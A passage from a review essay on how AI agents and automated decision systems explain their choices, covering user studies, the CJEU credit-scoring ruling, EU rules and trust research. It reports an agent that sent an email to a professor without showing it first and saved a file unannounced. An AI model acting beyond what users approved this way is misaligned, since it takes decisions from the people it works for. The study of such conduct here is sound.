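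This makes it harder to use contrastive explanations that rely on the user to name the alternative. A teacher who has never heard of residents' tickets cannot ask why the agent chose them, so the alternative has to come from a source other than the user.

More capable agents will not solve this by themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that even if an agent always finds a correct answer to the task as stated, that answer may be wrong for a particular user. Software can guess a user's preferences from past behaviour, but it will always lack some facts about the user's situation.

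### What people wanted an agent to explain

Three Apple researchers and a colleague at Carnegie Mellon studied which of an agent's choices people want to hear about (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*). They asked 20 employees of a large technology company to try a web agent, which was really a researcher in another room who read each request and moved the mouse. Half the participants booked holiday homes and half shopped for tablets.

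The researchers built problems into the tasks. A request for a trip to Springfield could have meant any of several towns. The agent kept searching for a colour that the shop didn't sell, and it picked the wrong dates or the wrong warranty. In one task it was about to pay for a booking, and in another it opened a live chat with customer service. It gave no reasons for any of this, and the chat window showed only that it had finished or that the user had interrupted it. Participants therefore described explanations they would have liked, and nobody tested whether they would have helped.

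Users disagreed about whether the agent should make assumptions without telling them. Some were happy for it to guess when the options led to similar results. One of them objected only when the agent had chosen between two completely different products. Another user never wanted it to guess, because a shopper taken straight to one product might not learn about the other. Several wanted the agent to stop and ask.

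One participant made a useful distinction between steps and decisions. The participant saw no value in being told that the agent had clicked the only button on a page, but wanted any decision to come back to the user. This partly agrees with the kitchen robot survey, in which people wanted explanations of surprising actions. But surprise is a poor trigger for explaining unstated assumptions, because users may not notice them in time, as when the aquarium price surprised the teacher only after it was too late.

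People also wanted more explanation on sites they didn't know. One participant said that when registering a bus card for the first time, they would want the agent to go step by step and explain as it went, even though little would be at stake. On familiar sites, people were comfortable leaving the work to the agent.

Participants mostly wanted a chance to refuse a purchase before the agent made it. One wanted the agent to log in and enter the payment details without reporting anything, then stop just before the final click. Another thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza without asking, but not for something expensive. The live chat with customer service also alarmed one participant, who had expected the agent to ask whether this was a good time to talk.

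Cheng and colleagues decline to turn these wishes into recommendations, which is sensible because all the participants worked for one technology company, and the survey of pancake robots and drones showed that people can prefer an explanation that lowers other people's confidence in a correct action. But researchers have built and tested three ways of telling users about an agent's choices, which differ mainly in when the user finds out.

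### A plan before the agent starts

The agent can list its intended steps and wait for the user to approve or change them. Some participants in the Apple study wanted a plan every time, with risky steps such as payments marked, so they could check that the agent had understood them. Others thought plans were worth reading only for long, complicated or unfamiliar tasks.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested this arrangement with everyday tasks in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). They studied ways to involve users in both stages, such as letting them split or delete steps in the plan and confirm or reject actions as the agent carried it out. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, summarise one of the study's findings as users easily "mistrusting" agents whose plans seem plausible but contain subtle errors. They presumably mean that users trusted these agents when they shouldn't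 have, since a plan that seems plausible gives little cause for suspicion.

This could happen because readers judge a plan largely by whether each step sounds sensible, and a language model can make almost any step sound sensible. People who were given the one-sided explanations of exam answers had much the same difficulty.

Even a correct plan would probably not have helped the teacher. "Find the ticket page, select tickets for 50 children and six adults, and add up the price" has no errors, but it doesn't mention residency, because the agent would meet that question only when it reached the page. A plan can show that the agent has misunderstood the goal, but not how it will handle choices that neither it nor the user has foreseen. Participants in the Apple study wanted the agent to report any departure from an agreed plan. This would help when the agent changes course, but in the aquarium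 case it would have kept to its plan throughout and had no departure to report.

### Decisions shown while the agent works

Another possibility is to report the agent's choices as it makes them. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe Sidecar, a browser extension from Google DeepMind that does this in a panel beside the agent's chat, in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. They first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent in case it went wrong, and one had caught it looking in the wrong folder. But most found the running reasoning trace hard to follow, and one person without a technical background had given up and "basically" trusted it.

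Sidecar replaces the trace with short "decision cards". It produces them in four steps:

1. It detects from the browser's network traffic that the user has sent a prompt and that the agent is working on it.
2. It collects the conversation, the reasoning trace and whatever the agent has produced so far. If the agent is writing code, Sidecar rebuilds the files from the incoming data. If it is making a video, Sidecar samples frames once there is something to sample.
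3. Once it has enough evidence, a small, fast language model picks out choices that the agent has made and the user's prompt left open. Each becomes a line of text under the side chat.
4. The user can click on a line to see the passage of code, reasoning or other evidence behind it. Sidecar removes lines that have gone out of date, and offers more of them the longer the wait lasts.

In the researchers' example, a product manager is building a web tool for organising potluck dinners. She reads on a card that the agent has chosen a formula for how many dishes a given number of guests will need. She had not thought about this, and now considers changing the formula to allow for different appetites.

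A separate model writes the cards, so they are not the agent's own account of its choices. One advantage is that a card can report a choice the agent did not recognise it had made. The user can also check the card against the code. But the card is better evidence of what the agent chose than of why, especially when the stated reason comes from a reasoning trace that may not be faithful.

Sixteen people tested Sidecar by each doing two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with it and one without. Half built small web tools and half made short videos. The typical wait lasted a little over a minute either way. People spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it, not counting time in other applications. With Sidecar, they also felt more involved in what the agent was doing, with a median rating of 5 out of 7 compared with 3.5, and said they had considered more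 alternatives.

The tradeoff was more mental effort, with the median rating rising from 2.5 to 5. People welcomed the effort of thinking about their task but were less pleased about having to work out what a suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's work. One person described getting caught in a loop of thinking ahead about thinking ahead.

While the agent was still working, six participants noticed it had made decisions they didn't want. One saw what kind of game it was building, realised they wanted a different one, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen. Other cards were accurate but unwelcome. A designer who couldn't code saw several about an algorithm, which she had been happy to leave to the agent, when she wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font. An agent makes far more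 choices without asking than any user wants to review, and the ones that matter differ from person to person.

The experiment provides limited evidence about decision cards. Pu and colleagues tested the cards together with Sidecar's other functions, which suggested new features and let people chat with it about the task. They did not plant bad decisions to see who would catch them, or measure whether people relied on the agent more or less. Five participants said Sidecar's novelty affected how much they engaged with it.

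### Alternatives shown afterwards

The third design lets the agent finish and then shows the user other outcomes it could have reached. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call such a display a path map. Their experiment measured how far people deferred to the agent, which the Sidecar experiment did not.

The researchers chose data analysis because reasonable analysts often get different results from the same data, depending on which variables and statistical methods they use. The participants were 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. The two questions were whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and what helps capuchin monkeys win fights. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses that human experts had worked out and an AI agent had run. The results ranged from positive to negative.

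Participants stated what they believed, looked at the agent's work, and stated their belief again. On one question they saw a single analysis, which was always the one with the highest or the lowest result. On the other they saw either three analyses or all nine, laid out in a grid that showed which choices had led to which result. The researchers measured deference with a standard formula:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief).

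Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 has given the advice a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

| Measure | Change when people saw several analyses | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | 103 to 173 |
| Effort due to the difficulty of the material (1–9) | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.09 |
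| Effort due to the way it was presented (1–9) | +0.41 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| Effort that went into learning (1–9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to 0.51 |

People deferred much less to an extreme result when they could see other results beside it. The display with several analyses took them over two minutes longer to use and required more effort. It is uncertain whether they put more effort into learning. About two thirds still preferred this display.

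The experiment's design accounts for some of the drop in deference, because the single result was always extreme and almost any second result would move a reader back towards the middle. If the agent had reported the middle result, seeing it alone would have done little harm by this measure. I still think the comparison is fair.

 A user who sees only one result has no way of telling whether it is typical.

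People's best guesses changed, but they remained almost as certain of them, even though the analyses disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. The range of values they considered plausible widened only slightly, and the interval for that change includes zero. One person chose the analysis in the grid that best fitted their existing beliefs. Two worried that others would deliberately run many analyses and report the one they liked.

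The experiment also shows how rarely people think of alternatives unprompted. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a particular variable or model. Ten more wanted to change the variables or the model but did not say how. Like the teacher, most of them could not have asked why one option was chosen over another, because they had no other option in mind.

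Showing nine analyses instead of three may have reduced deference slightly more, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm this. A few analyses might therefore be enough, which would save users effort.

Producing the alternatives is the harder problem. Human experts supplied them here, but an agent buying aquarium tickets would have to recognise for itself that residency was a choice. Sidecar attempts something like this, but Pu and colleagues do not report how many decisions it missed. Some tasks also leave nothing to compare afterwards, since an agent can run an analysis nine ways but should buy the tickets only once.

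### Feeling in control and catching mistakes

Sidecar's users felt more involved, but that is weak evidence that they would have caught a mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people thought they had overseen a coding agent with whether they fixed the defects in its work. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the tests supplied with the task, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a planted defect. The researchers had warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

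Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better indicator of success, averaging 4.1 when they had fixed the defect and 3.5 when they had not. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though part of that time must have gone into the repair.

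Most people checked the code, but many checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really done, and then did three more. This table gives the share of hidden-defect tasks in which they reached each stage:

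| Stage | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the supplied tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

Participants checked no more often in the second round, but they recognised and fixed significantly more defects. Their confidence hardly changed. The improvement may be partly due to practice, or to suspicion, since one participant said the results had made it seem that the questions contained traps.

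Suspicion may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint. If the pattern holds, an occasional obvious error may not be enough to keep users alert.

Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary what the agent told people about its code, so their study cannot show whether better reasons would have helped. But their results suggest that a helpful reason would have to include what the code or its tests leave out. "I added up the approved charges" would be a true description of the faulty code, but readers would have to notice that it leaves out refunds. If the agent had said "The tests do not cover refunds", they would have known what to check. Some participants asked the agent to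 handle unusual cases or write more tests. This can work, but only if the user can tell what the new tests leave out.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. An agent lets people produce work they could not have done themselves, which makes it hard for them to judge that work.

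### Three kinds of explanation

In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026), the latter of whom also worked on the dating-site experiment, argue that agents should explain more as they need fewer instructions. They propose three types of explanation. The right-hand column of this table applies each type to the aquarium tickets, supposing that several agents had shared the work.

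| Type | What it covers | The aquarium tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Action-process | The steps, their order, the reasons for them and which agent took each one | One agent read the ticket page, and another bought residents' tickets |
| Uncertainty | Assumptions, gaps and unreliable sources | The first agent assumed that all 50 children live in the state |
| Coordination | How the agents divided the work and settled disagreements | A third agent confirmed the price, but from the same page |

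Action-process explanations are closest to what agents already provide. Jang and Sundar complain that ChatGPT's agent mode displayed so many small steps that users might give up on reviewing them. When a mistake would have serious consequences, they would rather have the agent show its planned steps beforehand, with a label for each agent's role. The label "Curator" means the agent has gathered information, so the user should check its sources, and "Co-Author" means it has helped with the writing, so the user should check that the text says what they meant.

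Uncertainty explanations would have helped the teacher most. They are also the hardest to provide, because an agent may be unable to predict what it will be unsure of. The proposal is therefore to give them during or after the task and let users give new instructions at that point. In ChatGPT's agent mode, users could only pause the agent or take over the browser.

Coordination explanations deal with the newer problem that people may take agreement between agents as confirmation, because they tend to believe a conclusion that several sources agree on. That agreement adds very little evidence if the agents all read the same web page or share the same mistaken assumption.

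The three types are a useful checklist, but the paper is an argument and reports no experiment. It warns that people defer to agents presented as specialists, yet its proposal to use official-sounding labels such as "Curator" could encourage that deference. It also suggests letting users choose which explanations they see and when. That would suit the designer who wanted to hear about fonts and not algorithms, but it would not have helped the teacher, who had no reason to ask for an explanation about residency.

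### Asking first

A more basic objection is that an agent should ask before doing something the user might not want, and that a good explanation afterwards is a poor substitute for asking.

Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. The students rated how much they wished the agent had asked before acting, on a five-point scale. The average was 4.65 for the email task and no more than 2.85 for any other. Trust was also lowest for the email task, at 3.10, compared with 3.80 or more for the others. When asked what had been confusing or risky, all 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation. One of them had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should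 have stopped for a review.

The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning that people regret what the agent did even though it did it well. However, students also rated the email the least successful of the five tasks (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the lost trust may have been about quality. High stakes alone don't explain the regret. When the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit, a mistake could have hurt the student's grade, yet few students wanted it to ask first. The agent had only given advice, and the student could still check the file.

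In another task, explaining afterwards would have been enough, unlike with the email, which no explanation could have brought back. The agent drew up a two-day schedule and saved a copy in the student's folder without saying so. Eight students were surprised to find the file, and one complained that the agent hadn't mentioned it, which a sentence afterwards would have fixed.

An agent that asked about every choice would give the user little reason to delegate, and people who face constant requests stop reading them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People explicitly approved most of the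 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done at the time they occurred. Letting people write rules in advance blocked fewer such actions than case-by-case approval did.

Good timing may make an agent's requests less burdensome. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during the task instead of only at the end. But this preference does not show that people answer better when asked during the task.

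The aquarium example also counts against relying on permission alone. The agent reported a price and bought the tickets only after the teacher told it to. Its request failed because it left out the one assumption the teacher could have corrected. If the agent had asked whether to buy 50 *residents'* tickets, it would have stated that assumption while asking for permission.

The agent should ask permission before taking an action that the user cannot undo, and the request should include the assumptions behind the action. For choices that are easy to reverse, a short note afterwards is usually enough and avoids interrupting the user. This recommendation is an inference from separate studies. None of them compared asking permission with explaining afterwards for the same action, so nobody knows how many mistakes users would catch with each approach. Both approaches also depend on the agent,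 or a second program monitoring it, recognising that the agent has made an assumption.

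## Refused loans, dismissed workers and court rulings: reasons owed to the person affected

The teacher who bought the aquarium tickets had chosen to use an agent and could stop using it. When a bank's software turns down someone's loan application, or a delivery app closes someone's account, that person did not choose the software and often cannot avoid it. The software works the same way whether or not they trust it. They need a reason mostly so they can find out whether the decision was mistaken or unfair, and what they can do about it.

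### Reasons as a check on power

Power is arbitrary when the people who hold it can use it for any reason or none, and do not have to answer to those affected. A bank can have a sound reason for every refusal and still hold arbitrary power over applicants, if they cannot find out its reasons or make it correct a bad one.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh illustrates this in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) with Josef K. from Kafka's *The Trial*. The police arrest him without telling him the charge, he never learns the rules of the court, and the authorities execute him a year later. He cannot prove his innocence without knowing the charge, and he could not have obeyed rules that nobody had told him.

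Her real example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to score teachers and help identify the ones to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and the dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

Vredenburgh also notes two justifications in British law for making officials state their reasons. Reasons show other people how the officials are likely to decide in future, and they let the person who lost find out whether there are grounds for an appeal. A duty to give reasons probably also restrains officials, since it is awkward to ignore a reason they gave one applicant when the next is in the same position. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's broader argument that people must be able to know about and challenge any power that governs them, and that opaque software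 may make this impossible.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not be relied on to pay. The Court of Justice of the European Union calls her CK in its ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. When CK asked for this information, the firm sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It did not tell her how those data had produced the score.

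The score showed that CK had very good credit standing. But the profile that the phone company relied on had rated her unable to afford €10 a month, so the Vienna court that later heard her case saw clear signs that the firm's information was contrary to the facts. The explanation she received was vague and apparently did not reflect how she had actually been rated.

An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that the firm had broken the law. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the firm had already told her enough, although the firm had given her nothing new since the ruling. She went back to court, where an expert proposed that the firm disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have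 to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. The Court held that neither a complex formula on its own nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do so even if the calculation is complicated. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell applicants how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

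The Court based these requirements on the explanation's purpose. The GDPR lets people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it. This argument applies whether or not an explanation makes people trust the firm.

The words "actually applied" in effect require faithful explanations. The Court added that if the real profile differed from the score CK received, the firm must explain how it reached the real profile. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, and CK may have no direct way to check whether an explanation is true. If the firm claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must show that information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much CK may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal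 a trade secret.

The Court's judgment came more than five years after CK won her case in 2019, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. Even then, the judgment did not end the dispute, because the Court interprets EU law and leaves the case itself to the national court, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### One refusal, explained three ways

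An invented case shows what lies between a bare result and a complex formula. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 600 on

score = 690 + 4*y* − 2*d* − 30*l*,

where *y* is the number of years the applicant has been in their current job, *d* is the percentage of their monthly income that goes on debts, and *l* is the number of late payments on their file. Ines has been in her job for one year. She spends €1,000 of her €2,500 monthly income on debts, which is 40%, and her file shows one late payment. Her score is 690 + 4 − 80 − 30 = 584, so the lender refuses.

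| Explanation | What the lender could tell Ines |
|---|---|
| Formula | The equation above, her three values and the pass mark |
| Main reasons | Her debts are high for her income, and she has paid late |
| What would have changed the result | With debts of €800 a month, or with no late payment, she would have got the loan |

The formula contains the most information, and Ines could work out the other two explanations from it, but only because it has three terms. A real credit model may have hundreds, and some models have no formula that a person could follow.

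The main reasons are much easier to read, but they depend on a comparison that the lender chooses. Suppose the average successful applicant has spent six years in their job, spends 20% of their income on debts and has never paid late. Against this average, Ines loses 40 points for her debts, 30 for the late payment and 20 for her short time in the job. If the lender instead compares her with an ideal applicant who has ten years in the job and no debts, she loses 80 points for debts, 36 for time in the job and 30 for the late payment. Her time in the job has replaced the late payment as the second main reason, although neither she nor the formula has changed.

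Telling Ines what would have changed the result gives her something to act on. Debts of €800, or 32% of her income, would bring her score to exactly 600. Without the late payment, her score would be 614. But here too the lender chooses what to include. Suppose Ines has never paid late and the entry belongs to someone with a similar name. If the lender tells her only about the debts, she may spend a year paying them down because of a stranger's late payment. The statement would be true and follow the Court's suggestion, but she wouldn't learn about the mistake she could have contested.

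None of the three explanations gives Ines the lender's reason for counting these things. People left the same gap when they explained a self-driving car's braking by what would have prevented it, without giving its purpose. If the lender counts years in a job because it thinks people who often change jobs are more likely to lose their income, Ines could reply that she moved from a temporary post to a permanent one. She needs to know the rule's purpose to make this argument.

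### The duties as they stand in December 2026

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation when someone bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) gives credit scoring as an example in its manual on the article.

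The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a person made with the help of AI, while the GDPR's rules cover decisions that software makes alone. A guide for companies, *EU AI Act Article 86*, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duty to explain. That date comes from the Act's original timetable, and the European Commission has since proposed postponing other rules for high-risk systems. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that people could lose this right if an organisation argues that its system only does preparatory work and is therefore not high-risk.

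New consumer credit rules have given borrowers in the EU further rights since 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), whenever software was involved in assessing a borrower, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation, state their view, and have a person review the decision. The article also reports doubts about whether such rights will help. One legal scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three German researchers argue that the most popular methods of explaining a model cannot show a person whether the decision about them was wrong.

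About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026), and they can lose their income overnight if a company switches off their account. The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) aims to make the software that manages them more transparent and accountable. It gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions about their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). A platform that suspends or closes a worker's account must also give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

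These rights depend on national laws, which EU countries had to pass by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reports that only four met the deadline.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", which resemble the second explanation Ines might get. Under Regulation B, the federal rule on these notices, the lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The lender does not have to tell the applicant what would have changed the result.

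### When people decide not to appeal

Even a faithful and readable explanation may affect people against their interests. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

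Both explanations significantly raised trust. On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their emotional confidence in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. They also became less inclined to appeal:

| Explanation | Intention to appeal (1–7) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

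The average participant still leaned slightly towards appealing after either explanation. People who imagine losing a case may also behave differently from people who have lost one.

The researchers attribute the rise in trust mainly to a feeling of being respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that by giving an explanation, a court shows that it respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. Courts owe people respect, so the result is partly welcome, but a polite, uninformative explanation might convey respect just as well, as empty reasons perhaps did at the photocopier. The court experiment had no group that received one. The two explanations also had similar effects on appeals, although only one was about the participant's own case.

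The researchers suggest that explanations can strengthen the perceived legitimacy of court decisions. Fewer appeals are a gain when the rulings are right, because hopeless appeals cost money and delay other cases. When a ruling is wrong, an appeal may be the only way to correct it. Suppose courts make 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the people affected appeal. If explanations lower the appeal rate to 40% for correct and wrong rulings alike, the courts avoid 90 pointless appeals, but ten more people live with a wrong ruling. That trade-off might be acceptable for parking fines, but not for prison sentences.

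These figures are based on the assumption that explanations discourage everyone equally, but a good explanation would affect people differently depending on whether the ruling was right. Someone who read that the AI had counted another person's conviction would appeal, while someone who found no fault in the reasoning might give up. Explanations would then reduce appeals against right rulings and increase them against wrong ones. The published comparison from Dublin does not separate right rulings from wrong ones, so it cannot show whether this happens. Researchers could test it by planting a mistake in half the rulings and checking whether explanations made people more likely to appeal against those. Courts should not assume that people would notice such mistakes, because explanations made some students trust an unreliable aid too much when they were looking for camouflaged soldiers.

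Explanations may also do little to reduce objections to automation itself. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 264 people judge the fairness of legal decisions. They conclude that full automation makes decisions seem less fair, while a mixture of human and AI may preserve trust.

### Loan officers who would rather not know

A loan officer could also use an explanation to notice that the software was treating an applicant unfairly, which would spare the applicant a dispute. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School tested whether people in this position want explanations. In his main experiment, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants acted as loan officers for a private lender and decided how to allocate a real interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one as low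 risk and the other as high risk.

About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them. This gap alone does not show avoidance, because participants may have been uninterested in the explanation. Chan got better evidence by varying how participants were paid. Those who earned a bonus if the borrower repaid, and so shared the lender's interest, were more likely than others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation, especially when they knew that it might involve race or gender. In one version of the experiment, which drew attention to checks on fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment.

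When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, this difference almost vanished. So the participants with a bonus probably wanted to avoid learning that the profitable choice was discriminatory. But more than half of all participants skipped the explanation, so most of those who skipped it must have had other motives.

In a second experiment, which did not concern fairness, an AI had labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate, and their offers fell by 25.6%. The news should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now disregard the label if it was based on the gap, but it might still be right if it was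 based on something else. Offers rose, by 23.7%, only when the researcher took participants through this logic.

The borrower is usually the one who knows what happened during the gap. If only the lender gets the explanation, it goes to someone who may not want it or see its value, and who lacks the information needed to use it. This is a practical reason to give explanations to the people affected, regardless of what the lender's staff also see.

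### Whether people have a right to reasons

Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanation without mentioning trust. She thinks people have a right when it protects an important and widely shared interest from a serious threat, nothing else protects that interest equally well, and the burden it imposes is tolerable. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, her term for the ability to look after one's own interests when dealing with an institution. People do this by having a say in the institution's rules, planning their lives around them, and getting mistakes and unfair treatment corrected, all of which require knowing the rules.

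People have a strong interest in an explanation when an institution has power over them that they cannot reasonably avoid. Anyone can avoid a shop whose recommendations they dislike, but it is hard to live without credit, work or dealings with the state. Vredenburgh thinks institutions must have a duty to explain, because otherwise they would do so only when it suited them. Chan's findings on loan officers give some support to this.

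She asks institutions to give a general description of the rule, the reasons for having it, and information about what usually leads to a good outcome, but not to reveal everything. A general description can be enough to help people find errors in their own cases, as an Australian programme for detecting welfare fraud shows. The programme spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six, it would assume they earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when they had no income, and demand money back. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see what was wrong with their own debt notices without a personal explanation.

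Many people would still not know what to do with a rule, so Vredenburgh also wants institutions to provide experts free of charge. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them they had forgotten to sign a form. Experts who deal with many cases could also notice patterns that a single applicant would not.

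Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) offer the strongest reply in *No right to an explanation*. They argue that in most cases a right to an explanation is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or less effective than the alternatives at giving people what they want from it. Ines, for example, may get her loan without ever learning how the model works if she can see her file, correct it and have a person reconsider her application. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right.

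Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the reasons people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from an automated system, and so recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. For example, an audit could show that a lender refuses women more often than men with the same finances, which no single applicant could discover from the explanation of her own refusal.

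Audits and access to files would probably do more good than explanations in many cases, but people would still need explanations. An audit of thousands of loans would not reveal that Ines's file contains a stranger's late payment. She could find it by reading the file, but a real file may have hundreds of entries, and she would not know which ones had mattered. Vredenburgh makes a similar point about Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint, which most applicants with the same evidence would not have known to do. It is hard to say how rare such cases are, because people who never receive an explanation seldom find out that they needed one.

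Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on science. This is a fair criticism of laws that apply only to AI, but it is weaker against Vredenburgh, whose argument applies equally to a human official who follows secret rules.

Vredenburgh's stricter answer to the problem of impossibility is that when a decision imposes a serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, an institution should not use a system so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. She would accept rougher explanations for decisions that distribute benefits. Banning opaque systems could do harm, because a complex model may be more accurate, and Vredenburgh accepts that accurate models can help distribute benefits fairly. If an opaque model approved many creditworthy people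 whom a simple one would refuse, banning it would harm them in order to give reasons to the people who were turned down. Whether the ban would be worthwhile depends on how much accuracy the lender would lose, and on how many of the opaque model's mistakes people could have corrected if they had known the reasons.

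## Pooled results: when explanations improve decisions

The argument for banning opaque lending models is stronger if people who see a system's reasons catch its mistakes. Results on how often they do differ between experiments, and many experiments are too small to give a clear answer. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and estimates how much the true effect varies between settings.

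### Explanations and trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results. The average correlation between a system's explainability and users' trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), so explainability is associated with about 4% of the variance in trust. They call this correlation moderate in the abstract but weak in the body of the paper. It is weak by their own scale, on which moderate correlations start at 0.3.

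The results varied a lot, and chance explains only about 22% of that variation (I² = 78%). A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true correlation between 0 and 0.4, depending on the setting.

Atf and Lewis define trust as confidence that a system will perform correctly and predictably. Sixty of the studies measured it with questionnaires and 30 with interviews or observation, though it is unclear how the interviews yielded correlations. Where the same people rated both a system's explainability and their trust in it, the correlation may only show that people who like a system rate it highly on everything. The average also combines good and bad systems, so it does not show that the trust was warranted.

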